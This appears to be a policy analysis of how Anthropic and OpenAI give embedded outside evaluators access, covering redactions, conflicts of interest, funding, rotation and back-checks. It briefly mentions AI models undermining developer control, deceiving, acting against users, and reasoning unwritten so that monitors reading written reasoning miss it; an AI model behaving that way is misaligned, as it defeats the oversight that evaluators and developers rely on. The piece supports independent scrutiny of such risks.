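Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

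Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from these evaluators. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but withholding the architecture could affect an assessment. If the architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, any monitor that reads the written reasoning would be less effective. Anthropic is concerned about leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architectural details that are important enough, after an internal review, but Anthropic itself judges their importance.

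Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the level of risk, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR has said that its report will describe the limits of its access.

The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This reduces the number of people who could leak Anthropic's secrets, but the team's six members can't ask most of their colleagues to check their evidence.

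These terms come close to what Amodei promised. Reuters reported, in a story NDTV carried, that they followed difficult negotiations in which both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

A separate METR project shows how much redactions can matter. On 5 November METR published an analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish this finding even though it was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others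 to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust METR for part of the evidence.

### Less access, less freedom to publish

NDTV reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

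SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

Giving a new evaluator limited access at first makes sense. The reason for also limiting its freedom to publish is less clear, since an evaluator who has seen less has fewer secrets to reveal. Redactions in fixed categories would protect Anthropic's information in the first tier as well as they do in the others, without letting the company suppress a finding it dislikes.

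### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Its agreements with them differ from one another, although it announced them together.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
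| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

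The terms are a clear improvement on those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check accuracy. The contract excerpts it published treated an assessor's own work, the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. But in 2026, Transluce was able to publish its main terms before it started work.

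Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December. Transluce's staff will have privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and will read the models' raw reasoning. They can also study selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

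The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, since some of the worst incidents of 2026 arose before release. OpenAI may also redact other non-public information from the report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. The committee oversees OpenAI but is also part of the wider organisation, so it is a useful safeguard only if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

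Apollo Research's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld something for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable, since a training record that reveals a dangerous failure will often reveal a valuable training method too.

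METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The magazine is hardly neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the footnote it cites was written by OpenAI.

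Goodfire is the least like an independent examiner. It will use its tools to help OpenAI debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work, which seems right. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose owners might one day want to sell has a reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer.

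### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and calls the four assessors good choices, but concludes that the arrangements do not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks the arrangements may well satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a less demanding commitment that OpenAI signed later in September.

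OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. According to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

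Starting with a short pilot is reasonable, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. But Altman promised employee-like access without calling it a distant goal, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it within about five weeks. OpenAI's case will be stronger if the 2027 agreements are broader.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

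### Who may talk to whom

Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

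Suppose that five of the 100 people in a department know about a serious problem. If an evaluator interviews ten people chosen at random, it has about a 42 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five. With 30 interviews, the chance rises to 84 per cent. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be zero, even without bad intent, because managers tend to suggest the people who know the official account best.

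Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule is reasonable because an engineer may be wrong about another team's work, and publishing the mistake would be unfair to the company. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

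The rule has a worse effect on someone who wants to report a problem discreetly. An OpenAI employee who approaches Apollo knows that their employer will hear about it early in the conversation. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI could accept that proposal and still require separate confirmation before an evaluator publishes a technical claim.

### The Forum's conditions, one by one

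No arrangement meets all of the conditions in the Forum's letter, but most of the conditions have at least one agreement that comes close.

| Condition | Closest to meeting it | Clearest gap |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership by AI companies | METR and Transluce, both nonprofits | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 |
| No other significant business | Transluce, which accepts no payment for its pilot | Accenture, which is a large customer of Anthropic |
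| No pay that depends on findings | OpenAI, which said in 2025 that it never pays this way | An evaluator may still hope for another contract |
| Editorial control | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval |
| Openness about terms and limits | Transluce and Apollo | OpenAI may redact evidence behind their conclusions |
| Access like a privileged employee's | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |

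Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was small and falls well short of ownership, but it creates an odd conflict because Anthropic is OpenAI's rival. An investment could give an evaluator a reason to be harsh on the investor's competitors as well as lenient on the investor, so a register of conflicts should include both investors and their competitors.

The ban on contingent pay is the easiest condition to meet and probably achieves the least by itself, because an evaluator on a flat fee, like the New York garages, can still expect leniency to bring it more business.

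Editorial control also depends on timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline, a company could delay a report until nobody cared about the model. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days before publishing, and evaluators could use a similar limit, with a shorter one for findings that don't help an attacker.

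### An evaluator that sells its client's product

On 18 September, the same day as the Forum's letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would provide embedded evaluators. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

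Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture's consultants might have to explain it to clients they had advised to use the model.

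Anthropic sees Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI. Accenture can also hire on a scale that a small nonprofit can't, and it doesn't need Anthropic's money. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A nonprofit that got half its income from one AI company would be under much more financial pressure.

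That argument answers the worry about dependence on fees better than the worry about shared business. Accenture could earn far more from selling Claude-based services than from evaluating Claude. In October, Anthropic's criteria were that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet those criteria, but it fails the Forum's stricter condition on other significant business.

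American rules bar a financial audit firm from owning shares in its client, accepting contingent fees from it, or having a direct business relationship with it other than as an ordinary customer. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, Accenture could probably keep buying Claude Code for its own staff, but a joint business selling Claude services to others would almost certainly disqualify it.

Faculty could keep its evaluators apart from Accenture's sales staff, set their pay independently of Claude sales, and let them publish without approval from Accenture's management. These measures would help, although Accenture's senior executives would still be responsible for both the evaluations and the sales. It would be safer to treat Faculty's work as extra testing and to rely on METR, or another evaluator with no sales partnership, for the public verdict.

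### Limits on money and future jobs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes several protections against conflicts of interest. Lead auditors would hold no equity in the companies they audit and would wait out a cooling-off period before joining one. Auditing organisations would keep registers of conflicts and limit how much they depend on any single client.

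A ban on equity is particularly important when a company is about to list on the stock market. Suppose a lead evaluator owns $500,000 of shares in a company and expects a bad report to reduce their value by 10 per cent. She would lose $50,000 by publishing it. Her organisation can avoid this conflict of interest by requiring staff to sell such shares before they start, and by checking again each year. It should also ask about shares held by close family members.

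OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The disclosures should cover any job discussions, which played a part in the KPMG leaks.

A long ban on joining AI developers could discourage people from becoming evaluators. Few organisations need someone who can investigate deception in an advanced AI model, and the companies under evaluation are the largest employers of such people. A two-year ban covering every developer would be a severe penalty for a 28-year-old researcher. A one-year ban covering only the companies she evaluated, with some pay if she can't find other work, would be easier to accept.

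An evaluator with ten staff that receives half its income from one company could have to cut five jobs if it lost that client. With a 20 per cent limit on income from any one client, it could have to cut two. Small evaluators may find the limit hard to meet, since only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models and a new evaluator often begins with one client.

### Could the companies pay into a pool?

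Stanciuc reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources. Neither source exists yet. Transluce has refused payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors and that some declined.

Refusing the fee removes one source of pressure, but someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries. An evaluator funded by donors may afford only a few short projects. Donors can also have conflicting interests, such as shares in AI companies or strong views about how dangerous AI is, so an evaluator should disclose who its donors are.

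In a pool, several developers would pay into one fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators. The cost of the staff would be modest. Suppose five companies each had six embedded evaluators, and each evaluator cost $400,000 a year including overheads. The total would be:

5 × 6 × $400,000 = $12 million

That is 6 per cent of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation capacity. Computing would cost extra, perhaps a lot, but the developers already own or rent the machines.

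Keeping companies in the fund is difficult. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can threaten to withdraw, and the fund's managers may start choosing milder evaluators to stop it from leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent that. The US audit regulator gets most of its budget from a fee on listed companies in proportion to their size, so a company can't reduce its fee by complaining about an inspection. But audit firms are still paid by the companies they audit, so AI companies would need to go further than that model and pay their evaluators through the levy too.

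The fund's managers would also have to assign the evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Otherwise, a company could still reject anyone it found too strict. A reasonable compromise would let each company object to an evaluator for stated reasons, such as a security problem or a tie to a competitor, and let someone outside the company decide whether the objection is valid. OpenAI currently reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who will work in its offices.

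### How much of this does the law require?

The White House Accord commits its signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. A voluntary accord can therefore get companies to act, but a company that chose a friendly auditor, or stopped the assessments after a bad report, would face public criticism but not a fine.

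European rules are somewhat firmer. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories should use qualified independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The second exception may be necessary while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help new ones get started.

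ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, does not apply to embedded evaluators, because they don't issue those certificates. A contract could still borrow a rule from the general management-system standard, which bars auditors from auditing former consulting clients for two years. That would stop evaluators from judging safety tests they had recently helped a company design.

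Most embedded evaluators therefore rely on contracts they negotiated with the company they evaluate. The Forum wants governments or standards bodies to codify and enforce conditions like its own. This would help evaluators most in negotiations, because an evaluator asking for editorial control could point to a rule that applies to all its competitors. At present, a company can choose a less demanding evaluator instead.

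### Rotation inside an AI company

Rotating evaluators is of little use in OpenAI's current pilots, because the evaluators will leave before they have much time to become friendly with the staff. The bigger problem is that they have little time to learn OpenAI's systems. If Transluce's team needed two weeks for that, it would have only four left for the assessment.

At Anthropic the opposite problem could develop if the same six METR employees stayed for years. They would share an office with people who have similar training and interests, and may come to like and trust them. Clubic reported that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank regulators at least choose their own examiners, and critics still worry about capture.

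METR could replace two of its six people every six months. Each would then stay for 18 months, and after every change four of the six would have at least half a year's experience. But over three years, about 16 people would learn Anthropic's secrets instead of six, which would make a leak more likely and could lead Anthropic to restrict access. If METR replaced two people a year, fewer people would learn the secrets, and each would stay for three years.

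Replacing the whole organisation every few years would bring a fresher view but would be much harder, because so few organisations are as qualified as METR or Apollo. It would be more practical for METR to stay and for a second organisation to spend a few weeks each year reviewing part of its work, which would provide both a back-check and a fresh view.

### Checking the evaluators' work

An embedded evaluator may have to judge far more material than its staff can read. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

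A back-check would show how often this happens. Suppose an evaluator's AI agents classify 10,000 transcripts as harmless. A second team could pick 300 at random and read them without seeing the agents' explanations. If it found no mistakes, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 of the classifications was wrong. If it found 15 mistakes, there would probably be around 500 among the 10,000. The team would need a larger sample to find very rare failures, and it should also read everything the agents marked as doubtful.

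The second team needs to see the same transcripts, which is difficult under the current agreements. METR's embedded staff can't share Anthropic's material with most of their colleagues, let alone with another evaluator. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so they don't repeat one another's work, though METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour during training. If those two examined the same training run and reached different conclusions, OpenAI should let them publish the disagreement, as the Forum recommends.

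Companies could write a back-check into the original contract. The contract would name two or three other evaluators, and an outsider would draw one at random to repeat a sample of the work under the same confidentiality rules. The first evaluator would know that someone might check its work but not which part, and the company could not choose a reviewer after seeing the result.

### Exam safeguards in AI evaluation

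| Safeguard | Has any evaluator or company adopted it? | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No pay linked to the result | Yes. OpenAI said in 2025 that it never makes such payments | Weak by itself: New York garages were lenient with inspectors on hourly pay |
| Payment from an outside fund | Not yet. Anthropic supports the idea but pays Accenture directly | Good: it was part of the Gujarat system that cut false reports by about 80 per cent |
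| Someone else chooses the tester | Apparently not. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators | Good: it was part of the same system, and competition for customers made inspectors in Chile more lenient |
| Cooling-off periods | Yes, in OpenAI's protocols | Limited: the KPMG case shows the danger but doesn't measure the remedy |
| Rotation | No schedule announced, though OpenAI's pilots are short | Mixed: useful for factory and restaurant inspectors, but with little benefit for American audit partners |
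| Back-checks | Only partly, where METR and Apollo study similar questions at OpenAI | Strong: retests exposed false results in Chicago schools, and back-checks were part of the Gujarat system |
| Separation of staff | Yes. METR's team at Anthropic works apart from its colleagues | Mostly from individual cases of fraud |
| A record of requests and refusals | Yes. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined | Mostly from individual cases, such as the Moscow doping data |
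| Protected reporting | Partly. Transluce can go to a board committee, but Apollo can't talk privately with any employee who approaches it | Fairly good: tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in one survey |
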